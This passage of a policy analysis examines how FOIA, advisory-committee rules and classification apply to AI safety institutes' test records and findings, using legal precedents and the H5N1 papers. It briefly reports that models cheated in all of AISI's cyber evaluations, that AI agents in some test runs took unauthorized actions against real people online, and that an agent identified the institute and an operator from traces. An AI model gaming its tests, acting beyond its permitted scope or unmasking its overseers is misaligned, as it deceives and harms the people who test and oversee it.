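The other two proposals differ in who would hold the records. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would use independent verification organizations and require approval before a model's release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The government evaluators' reports would normally be agency records under FOIA, unless Congress exempted them. Under the MONITOR Act, FOIA would normally cover the government's approval decision and whatever the verification organizations submitted, but not the papers they kept. Debate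 over both proposals has focused much more on who tests models and who can block them than on what the public would learn.

The White House may settle part of this sooner. Hashim and colleagues also report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. FOIA will generally not apply to the auditors' reports unless the government obtains them.

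### A dangerous finding before release

Rep. Ted Lieu's office attributes June's shutdown of the two Anthropic models to their hacking abilities. Under the middle position, officials would handle a similar finding more openly. Suppose a developer gives CAISSI a new model 30 days before its planned release. On day 10, the staff find that the model can break into software that many water plants use, with almost no expert help.

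| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | The developer and CAISSI's director | The full results, including the instructions that worked |
| By day 13 | The commerce secretary and the government's cyber defenders | The finding, the evidence and the likely harm |
| By day 13 | The maker of the water plant software | The flaw and how the attack works, but not necessarily which model found it |
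| Day 14 | The developer | An order delaying release until its safeguards pass a new test |
| By day 17 | Congressional committees | The order and the reasons for it, with a classified annex if needed |
| When the order becomes final or ends, or at release, whichever comes first | The public | A short finding: what CAISSI tested, what it found, what the government decided, and what it is withholding and why |
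| 90 days after the software maker learns of the flaw, unless CAISSI justifies an extension | Researchers and the public | Fuller results, without details that would still help an attacker |
| The next open advisory committee meeting | The public | The advisers' debate on whether the threshold for delaying a model was right |

Two of these deadlines are adapted from the July FRONTIER text. It gives private evaluators 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, and gives the secretary three days to send Congress a copy of an emergency order. The other deadlines are illustrations.

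Under the July text, the public would learn less than the table shows. The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and does not have to be public. If a developer waited until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the secretary took the full 30 days allowed to decide, five days would remain to issue a final order, which the secretary would have to publish. If the provisional order lapsed instead, the secretary would have to notify only Congress, within seven days. Requiring a public notice whenever an order lapses would close this gap.

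The case is harder if a developer cancels the release on day 11, after a private warning. The government has made no decision, so a duty to publish findings that support decisions would not apply. The public might still want to know that a company had built such a model, since another developer could soon build one too. CAISSI could publish a yearly count of serious findings without naming the companies. Under a similar rule in the July text, the under secretary would report safety incidents to Congress and the President in anonymous, aggregated form.

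The schedule also depends on CAISSI having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a separate framework, under which the center would have to test each model before release but could not block it. A developer could release its model if the center missed the deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the center could finish its tests on time. Writing public findings would take more staff time and strain CAISSI's small budget.

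### Who draws the lines

The main objection is that any such scheme lets officials withhold an embarrassing finding by labeling it raw testing. An official who wanted to keep CAISI's assessments of American models private could call them preliminary and hold them back indefinitely. The administration has already classified a framework that one of its officials had reportedly treated as unclassified.

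Even honest officials can take years to agree on how to define a legal category. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

Supporters can reply that the alternatives also let officials avoid disclosure. Full coverage depends on FOIA's exemptions, which agencies are the first to interpret, and a blanket exemption lets officials keep everything secret. That is true, but setting different duties for different functions still creates more categories, which gives officials more chances to choose a convenient one.

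Congress can make it harder to withhold findings than to publish them. It could require publication on a fixed date unless an official gives a specific, signed reason for delay. It could also treat any assessment as a finding once an official has relied on it to approve, restrict or clear a model. These rules would prevent the worst cases of relabeling findings to keep them secret, though officials might then avoid writing down what they relied on.

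Congress could also let someone with no stake in the outcome settle disputes about redactions. The July FRONTIER text falls short here because the company makes the redactions and the under secretary settles disputes about them. An under secretary whose office licensed the evaluator, and perhaps missed a warning, might prefer a public version with little detail. Removing the FOIA exemption would let a requester take the dispute to a judge. That would be slow, as Protect Democracy's suit shows, but companies and officials would know that someone independent might check their work.

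Employees are another check, since they may be the only people who know that a test result never reached the public version. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, notes that anyone could confidentially report a safety incident to the under secretary. It also notes that the bill left out whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. An engineer could therefore lose their job for reporting that a company had hidden a dangerous finding. The commentary recommends restoring the earlier language.

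## Whether disclosure would endanger security

Few people on any side of the debate want to publish working attack instructions. The sides disagree about how much of what AI bodies hold is that dangerous, and about whether existing exemptions already protect it. Three kinds of material, often mixed in one file, should be considered separately.

| Material | Example | How release could do harm | Main holders |
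|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous details | Instructions for an attack, or a software flaw that nobody has fixed | Someone could copy them | AI safety institutes and the vulnerability clearinghouse |
| Facts about detection | The dangerous abilities an institute does not test for, or tests badly | Someone could exploit what officials miss | AI safety institutes and intelligence agencies |
| Policy advice | Whether to license developers, or who should pay when a model causes harm | Rarely, unless it repeats material of the other kinds | Advisory committees and policy staff |

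CAISI and its British counterpart hold a lot of hazardous information and know a lot about the limits of their own tests, while PCAST's report on AI risks will probably be mostly advice. The security argument against disclosure is therefore much stronger for an institute's test files than for most committee meetings, and a committee can protect any classified briefings by closing only part of a meeting.

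### Classification and secrecy statutes

FOIA's first exemption protects classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if it falls into a listed category and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security, weaknesses in important systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The most dangerous findings from a cyber or biological test would easily fit these categories, and judges seldom overrule officials on whether a release would do damage.

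Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but the order then requires them to review each document separately, under the direction of the agency's head or another designated senior official. If the White House classified its model review framework only after Protect Democracy asked for it in August, the agencies should have to show that they followed this rule.

Classification also has a drawback for safety. Only people with a clearance and a need to know can read a classified finding about a model, and many of the engineers who could fix the model may have no clearance. An institute that classified all its alarming findings would keep them from some of the people best placed to act on them.

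FOIA's third exemption covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either forbid release outright, or set particular criteria or name particular types of material to withhold. If Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also specifically cite the exemption. The NSA has an especially broad statute, passed in 1959, that lets it withhold information about its functions and activities. The agency could probably use it to withhold AI benchmarks even if they were unclassified, but CAISI has no statute that broad.

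### The gap that Milner left

Some records would be dangerous to release but are neither classified nor covered by a secrecy statute. *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) made such records harder to withhold. The Navy stores weapons and explosives on Indian Island in Washington State. A local resident asked for the maps and data that the Navy used to work out safe distances between explosives. The Navy refused because the records could show a terrorist where an attack would do the most damage.

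The Navy relied on FOIA's second exemption, which covers internal personnel rules and doesn't seem to fit explosives maps. But in 1981 the D.C. Circuit had extended it to mostly internal records whose release would help people get around the law, and three other appeals courts had followed.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading 8 to 1, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the exemption covers only employee relations and human resources, such as hiring, discipline and pay. The Court accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting the maps, but told the government to use other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the older reading had worked sensibly for 30 years.

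The Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* reviews the remaining exemptions and concedes that some sensitive records will inevitably fit none of them.

The best substitute is the part of the seventh exemption that protects records compiled for law enforcement purposes if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety. Justice Samuel Alito suggested in *Milner* that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure, and that a record can qualify even if officials gather it for such a purpose only later. The D.C. Circuit has since taken a similarly broad view. In 2014 it let a commission that runs dams on the Mexican border withhold maps of the areas that would flood if a dam failed. In 2015, in a suit by EPIC over a plan for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, it held that an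 agency need not identify the particular people a release would endanger.

CAISI would find the exemption for law enforcement records harder to use, because it tests models and develops standards but does not enforce any law. It could argue that its tests help prevent crime, or that a report became a law enforcement record once the Bureau of Industry and Security used it to enforce export controls. A judge might accept either argument for a report on attacks against water plants, but probably not for routine testing.

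The remaining gap looks fairly narrow. FOIA's fourth exemption can protect information a company supplied, the fifth can protect staff drafts, and classification can protect information about serious threats to the country. A finished, unclassified report by CAISI's own staff on how a model helps fraudsters might fit none of these, since fraud seldom threatens national security or anyone's physical safety. This example is realistic, because Britain's AI Security Institute has published a method for studying AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime. The gap affects advisory committees too, since most of FACA's grounds for closing a meeting match FOIA's exemptions.

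Congress has filled a gap like this before without exempting a whole body. Less than a year after *Milner*, it let the defense secretary withhold security information about the Pentagon's critical infrastructure, including explosives. The secretary must first determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for withholding it. Congress could give the commerce secretary a similar power over hazardous details from AI tests and leave the rest of CAISI's records under the ordinary rules.

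### When harmless records add up

Officials also make what lawyers call the mosaic argument, that records which look harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a dated list of every test an institute has run contains no attack instructions, but a hostile government could use it to work out what the institute never tests.

American courts have often accepted that small facts can endanger security when pieced together. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and some of their institutions in a secret program on controlling human behavior, partly because foreign intelligence services could combine such details. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. Two judges accepted that a full list could show al Qaeda how the investigation was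 going. The third objected that they had deferred to the government without making it explain its reasons adequately.

An agency that makes this argument still has to show that the combined information would cause a harm that one of the nine exemptions covers. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the compilation reveals something that the individual items do not.

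A British case is closer to the position of an AI institute. In June 2024, Edward Williams asked the Home Office for all the reports of its Extremism Analysis Unit and a dated list of their titles. The Home Office refused to release even one title. A senior official, Anuj Mathew, testified that a full list would show extremists what the unit could do and where its gaps were. Williams replied that the unit did research, not spying, and that the Home Office had released 26 titles in 2019 without any proven harm.

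In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal sided with the Home Office on everything except those 26 titles. It gave weight to the department's "sincerely held views", as earlier rulings required, but its members also read all 216 titles and a sample of ten reports, and questioned Mathew in a closed session. They thought a complete list was very different from a partial one. They also rejected redaction, because a report with every clue to its subject removed would be meaningless.

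Mathew knew of no harm from the 2019 release, but he also had no access to information about whether there had been any. So the ruling rests on a prediction that the panel found convincing, and other tribunals do not have to follow it. The department's reasoning also has no obvious limit, since Mathew maintained that even old titles were still sensitive, and a requester who cannot see the list can hardly show that it is harmless.

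AI may strengthen the mosaic argument. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had tested an open-source AI agent in a sealed environment with some countermeasures. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent worked from traces inside a computer system, not released documents, but the test shows that software can now do some of this piecing together.

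On the other hand, the institute publishes a dated list of its research posts going back to early 2024, from which anyone can count how many concern hacking and how many concern biology. The list may leave out sensitive work, so it may not be the complete catalogue that Williams wanted. Still, the institute evidently does not think that every list of subjects helps an enemy.

### The H5N1 papers

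The closest precedent for an advisory committee handling hazardous details comes from flu research. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to estimate how flu might behave in people. H5N1 seldom infected people, but more than half of the confirmed patients had died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund the work, which both teams planned to publish in full, Fouchier's in *Science* and Kawaoka's in *Nature*.

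The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board is a FACA committee of outside experts that advises on biological research with dangerous uses. Its members discussed the papers in private. In December 2011 they unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The journals did not have to follow this advice.

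The board also wanted the full papers to go to scientists and health officials who had a real need for them, for example to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. The government did not find a workable way to do this in the next few months. In January 2012, leading flu researchers paused this type of experiment. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

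The board met again in late March for two days behind closed doors. Its members considered revised manuscripts, heard from both scientists and received an intelligence briefing. They then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. They explained that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that the findings could help with disease surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had assumed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

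Both opponents and supporters of full publication criticized the board's review. In a letter to the NIH that leaked in April, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that officials had arranged the March agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. The virologist Peter Palese thought the board's first advice had been the mistake. He had helped reconstruct the deadly 1918 flu virus, work that was published in full in 2005 after the same board reviewed it. He argued that other scientists had used that work to make people safer, and that censoring the new papers would prevent similar benefits.

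The reversal suggests that experts can misjudge a danger when they work from an incomplete description. It does not prove that the first advice was wrong, since the manuscripts had changed and a third of the voting members still objected to Fouchier's manuscript. Osterholm's complaint was also hard to check because the March meeting was closed, so the public could not compare the arguments the board heard for and against publication.

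The board's first plan failed mainly because it had no way to give the details to the people who needed them. An AI institute might handle a software flaw more easily, because it can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix, but it would have a similar problem with biological findings that many laboratories could use. Withholding the methods may also give less protection than it did in 2012. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, because the answer affects how well access controls on those tools work.

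No one has publicly traced an attack or outbreak to the two H5N1 papers. That is only partly reassuring about AI disclosures, because building a virus takes skill and a laboratory, while the code for a working cyberattack can be copied in seconds.

### What Britain's institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute now publishes findings that many governments would be tempted to keep secret. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

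The institute also disclosed what the attacks cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with almost 43 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker could learn from these numbers that such attacks are becoming cheap, but so could a hospital deciding how much to spend on security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the occasion to urge organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

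Much of the technical report deals with the limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses. No human or AI defenders were responding to the attack, one standard Windows protection was off, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. The institute also admitted that it had made a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. These caveats keep readers from overestimating the danger, and outsiders could not have supplied them without seeing how the institute ran the test.

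The institute published the models' goal, the general design of the network and the broad fields of knowledge the models drew on. It appears to have withheld the working material, since Zorz mentions no release of the tools the models built, the full logs of their runs or a copy of the network. Where to draw the line between the two is a matter of judgment, and the technical report includes some detail about methods.

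The December report was not unusual. In an April evaluation, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts, and it referred readers to a paper that describes the network more fully. The institute also discloses weaknesses in its own methods. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and in October it described security improvements to its testing systems and the work that remained.

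CAISI has stopped publishing test results on leading American models, but its closest foreign partner, Britain's institute, has published detailed results on OpenAI's models. This weakens any claim that a government must keep such results entirely secret. There may be a security reason to withhold particular American findings, such as those from the classified benchmarks, but a general halt would need some other explanation, or evidence that Britain's openness has done harm.

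### The encryption warning

The United States tried a more limited form of disclosure a day after the Zero Energy report. The NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

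*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. Readers had trouble reconciling the reassurance with the urgency. On December 6, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

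Withholding the methods is easy to defend while people still depend on the affected systems. The confusion arose because the agencies explained so little about the scale of the problem. Officials who reveal that a danger exists should also explain who needs to act and how soon, which they can usually do without giving hazardous details.

### Documented and predicted harm

There is little evidence that disclosure causes harm. The encryption warning caused some confusion, but the other disclosures (the 26 Home Office titles, the H5N1 papers, the NSCAI's records and the British institute's test results) have led to no publicly documented attack. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because attackers do not announce which documents helped them and officials had usually removed the most dangerous material before release. It therefore supports releasing screened findings but not the material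 officials removed.

Testing itself has caused a documented incident. On July 28, 2026, the British institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run one cyber challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and published its *Incident Report*, a full technical account, a week later. Protect Democracy argues that AI safety research depends on this kind of prompt disclosure because it lets other testers look for the same failure. That benefit, too, is mostly a prediction, though plausible.

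The best-supported security claim is that disclosing hazardous details would help attackers. Attackers could use such details directly, and the Zero Energy results show that the abilities are real. Claims that disclosure would reveal what a government can detect are harder to judge. The tribunal in the Williams case found one such claim convincing, but the British institute has published a good deal about the limits of its own tests without any known harm.

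There is hardly any evidence that disclosing ordinary policy advice would endanger security. Even the notice that exempted DHS's AI board from FACA contained no example of advice that would have been dangerous to make public.

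## Whether AI companies would stop sharing information

AI safety institutes rely on companies to let them test models before release, which no American or British law requires. Opponents of disclosure argue that if outsiders could request the institutes' records, companies would stop handing over unreleased models or would withhold the details that make testing useful.

Outsiders can already request records from both institutes. FOIA covers CAISSI, which was called CAISI until the fall of 2026, and the UK Freedom of Information Act covers the British institute. Both have tested models while subject to these laws. The claim that companies would stop sharing information must therefore be about a change in the law. It means either that companies would share less if Congress or Parliament narrowed the existing protections against disclosure, or that they would share more if an institute were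 fully exempt.

### What companies share now

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

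Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that staff can measure everything a model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Because this access is sensitive, a company would have good reason to worry about leaks.

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders cannot tell how long the center gets with a model or what it may publish. Britain's published agreement with OpenAI does not cover model testing.

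Companies recently held models back from the British institute, but for a different reason. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cited Politico. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

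The number of companies with American testing agreements has grown from two to five while FOIA applied. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on models from the first two companies, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies stayed and later renegotiated their agreements.

This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the claim, that companies would refuse to take part. It is weaker evidence about how much they share, because outsiders can't see what a company leaves out. Companies may also feel they have little choice about taking part. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the White House's voluntary review may be close to mandatory in practice, because staying out would hurt a company's reputation.

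Developers' lawyers take records requests seriously. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the June 2026 order's confidentiality protections critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure.

### What the fourth exemption protects

FOIA's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and a larger category of confidential commercial or financial information. The D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. In 2001 it held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product rather than the process of making it. By that reasoning, trade secrets could include a developer's training method but not a model's score on a hacking test.

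The larger category covers information that is commercial or financial, comes from a person or organization outside the federal government, and is privileged or confidential. Courts interpret "commercial" broadly, though the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption cites a ruling that possible harm to a company's reputation is not enough on its own.

Courts have changed the meaning of "confidential" three times:

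- **1974.** In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.
- **1992.** In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the same court kept that test only for information that companies had to provide. If a company had volunteered the information, it was confidential as long as the company did not customarily release it. The case concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry group had given to regulators.
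- **2019.** In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test for both kinds.

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much each store took in food stamps per year. A trial court ordered release because the predicted harm to the stores was speculative. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

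The ruling matters more for information that a future law might force AI companies to hand over than for voluntary AI testing, because *Critical Mass* already protected what companies volunteered. The ruling is often described as a large expansion of secrecy, and *More “Substantial Harm” Than Good* (Kirtley, Memmel and Anderson, 2020) proposed rewriting the exemption in response.

In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that, under FOIA's foreseeable-harm rule, an agency withholding a company's confidential information must foresee that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. This restores part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed, at least in courts that follow *Seife*.

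According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the government can assure companies of privacy either expressly or by implication. Under the same guidance, if an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish certain information, that information is no longer confidential once they submit it. CAISSI could therefore prevent many disputes by listing in each agreement the results it intends to publish.

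A promise of transparency would have to be specific to make a company's documents public. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked for the documents that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to clear the plane to fly again. Both the FAA and Boeing had promised transparency. Tatel (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FAA's refusal to release the documents because those general promises were not a commitment to release them.

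### Notice to the company

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency generally has to consult a company before it releases information that could be confidential. It works like this:

1. The agency tells the company about the request.
2. The company can object and explain why it considers the information confidential.
3. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it sends the company its reasons and a release date.
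4. The company can sue to block the release, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose such information without legal authority. Officials could in theory be prosecuted for releasing too much, while the worst result of withholding too much is a lawsuit against the agency, so they have a reason to side with the company in doubtful cases.

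### Joint research agreements

AI companies should worry about one gap in the fourth exemption, which protects what the government gets from a company but not what the government finds out for itself. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), a publisher of product ratings asked for the results of government tests on hearing aids. The federal court in New York held that the exemption did not cover the test data because government staff had produced it with their own expertise and equipment, even though the hearing aids came from outside the government.

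When a federal laboratory and a company sign a cooperative research and development agreement, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a lets the agency withhold results of the joint work from FOIA disclosure for up to five years after they are produced. This applies only to results that would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information if the company had supplied them. Because the protection is optional, CAISI could agree to protect some results and publish others.

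A developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the five-year shield expired, so a report released then would be of little use to customers, though it might still interest historians.

It is unclear whether this protection from disclosure covers CAISI's model tests. NIST required members of its AI safety consortium to sign the type of agreement that creates the protection, but it described its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which would not create it on their own. The text of the current agreements would settle the question, which is another reason to publish them.

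The hearing aid tests, run by the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), also offer some evidence about cooperation. In January 1974, more than four years after the ruling, *Acoustical Performance of a Group of Hearing Aids* (Burnett and Bassin, 1974) still reported measurements for every model submitted for regular testing. NIST later noted that the results had reached private clinicians and, through them, the public. There is no count of manufacturers before and after the ruling, and they had a strong reason to keep participating because the Veterans Administration bought hearing aids. AI companies that want government contracts have a similar reason.

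### Sorting an evaluation report

Suppose CAISSI tests an unreleased model for a month and writes a final, unclassified report. Someone requests it under FOIA the day after the model's release. These are the likely results if no joint research agreement applies:

| Part of the report | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture and training methods | Withheld | Trade secrets, or confidential information from the company |
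| The developer's private test results | Withheld, unless it has published them | The developer supplied them and keeps them private |
| Names of customers with early access | Withheld | Confidential business information |
| The release date the developer gave in advance | Released | No longer secret after the release |
| CAISSI's description of its own tests | Mostly released | Government work, though security exemptions may cover some details |
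| Scores from CAISSI's tests | Probably released | Government results, as with the hearing aids |
| CAISSI's explanation of why the model failed a test | Released in part | Government analysis, minus anything that reveals the design |
| Terms of the testing agreement, attached to the report | Mostly released | Courts have often treated negotiated terms as not "obtained from" the company |

The scores are the part most likely to be disputed in court. The company could argue that CAISSI relied so heavily on company information that the results were not really independent. Courts have accepted this argument for government reports that summarize or closely build on a company's data. The argument is weaker when CAISSI tests the model with its own questions, because the company supplied the model but not the findings.

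The explanation of the failure would take the most work to redact. The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), as summarized by Justia. An agency that includes a company's secrets in its own comments can often still release part of what it wrote. But the FAA showed that releasing its comments would reveal Boeing's confidential information. CAISSI could make redaction easier by putting the company's information in a separate annex.

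If a joint research agreement did apply, the government could withhold the scores and the explanation for up to five years. The model's design would stay secret either way, so the company's main loss under ordinary FOIA rules would be control over the release of the government's own conclusions.

### Aviation safety reports

Aviation has the longest experience with voluntary safety reporting. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

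The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. More flights and online filing account for some of that growth.

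NASA also puts many of the reports, with identifying details removed, in a database that anyone can search. Pilots evidently will report their errors to a program that publishes the reports, if the program protects them.

Congress added specific protections later. In 1996 it barred the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency found that disclosure would discourage people from submitting it. In 2012 it exempted several kinds of airline safety reports and flight data from FOIA. NASA's program was already 20 years old when the first of these laws passed, so neither law can explain the program's early growth.

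The laws may have mattered more to airlines, whose position is closer to that of AI companies. In 1997, congressional auditors found that four American airlines had programs to analyze routine data from flight recorders. Airlines and pilots told the auditors they feared punishment, lawsuits and public release of the data. Such programs later became common at large airlines. But the FAA also limited its use of the data for punishment in 2001, so it is hard to say how much the protection from records requests contributed.

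An AI institute can copy only part of aviation's system for reporting safety incidents. A report about a missed altitude is still useful without the pilot's name, and it could be about any of thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described.

### Cyber threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies nearly everything they had asked for. It protects them from lawsuits over cyber threat information they share under its rules, and exempts what they share with the federal government from FOIA. The Department of Homeland Security opened an automated system for exchanging this information in 2016.

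In June 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were sharing threat information through the system, although many more were receiving it. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of shared information had fallen by 93% from 2020 to 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One reason was that a major contributor had stopped using the system over unspecified security concerns.

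The legal protections were in force throughout the decline in participation, so a FOIA exemption is not enough to make companies share information. However, participation might have been even lower without the exemption, and there are no earlier years to compare because the system did not exist before the law.

The protections lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, according to Protect Democracy's complaint against the White House. A count of what companies shared before, during and after the lapse would be the most direct evidence available of whether they would stop sharing without the protections, although they might have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore them. The government could publish those totals without naming any company, and should do so before Congress relies on predictions about GOLD EAGLE, which appears to depend on the same law.

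### California's exemption for incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

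The act exempts three kinds of documents from the California Public Records Act: the incident reports, developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and reports from employees who raise concerns. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents in anonymous, combined form. The Public Records Act still applies to the office's other records.

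Companies must file the incident reports and risk summaries, so the exemption is not needed to keep them filing. The legislature's stated reason for it was that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Secrecy could still encourage companies to write fuller reports than the law requires, but it is too early to tell whether it does, because the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

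California's exemption is still broader than it needs to be. An incident report might describe an unfixed flaw in one paragraph and the company's slow response in the next, and the exemption covers both. A rule that protected only the dangerous details, or that expired when the company fixed the flaw, would serve the legislature's stated purpose just as well.

### What companies already publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long reports on the abilities and risks of their new models, often with results from hacking and biology tests. Anything in those reports is hard to withhold under FOIA. The Supreme Court wrote in *Argus Leader* that information can hardly be confidential "if its owner shares it freely".

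Companies still have reason to fear an institute's report. They choose which of their own results to publish and how to present them, but an institute might find a danger that the company missed or report a much worse score on the same kind of test. The public would learn most from those disagreements, and companies have the strongest reason to avoid them. This reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that all test results are trade secrets, but a weaker answer to the worry that companies will become more guarded.

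### If access were compulsory

Congress could remove companies' threat to withdraw by making access compulsory. The June 2026 order does not compel access, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Before 2019, FOIA gave less protection to information companies were required to submit than to information they volunteered, so companies could have objected to a requirement on that ground. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Argus Leader* mostly removed that objection. Congress could now require AI companies to provide access without leaving their trade secrets much more exposed than they would be under voluntary sharing.

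A law can require a company to hand over a model, even a version without safeguards, but it is harder to require engineers to mention an odd result that nobody asked about. Testers who have only a month may depend on that kind of help. A sensible law would require companies to provide access and basic documents, and would protect informal conversations through the fourth exemption and a clear promise of confidentiality.

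### Investors and rivals

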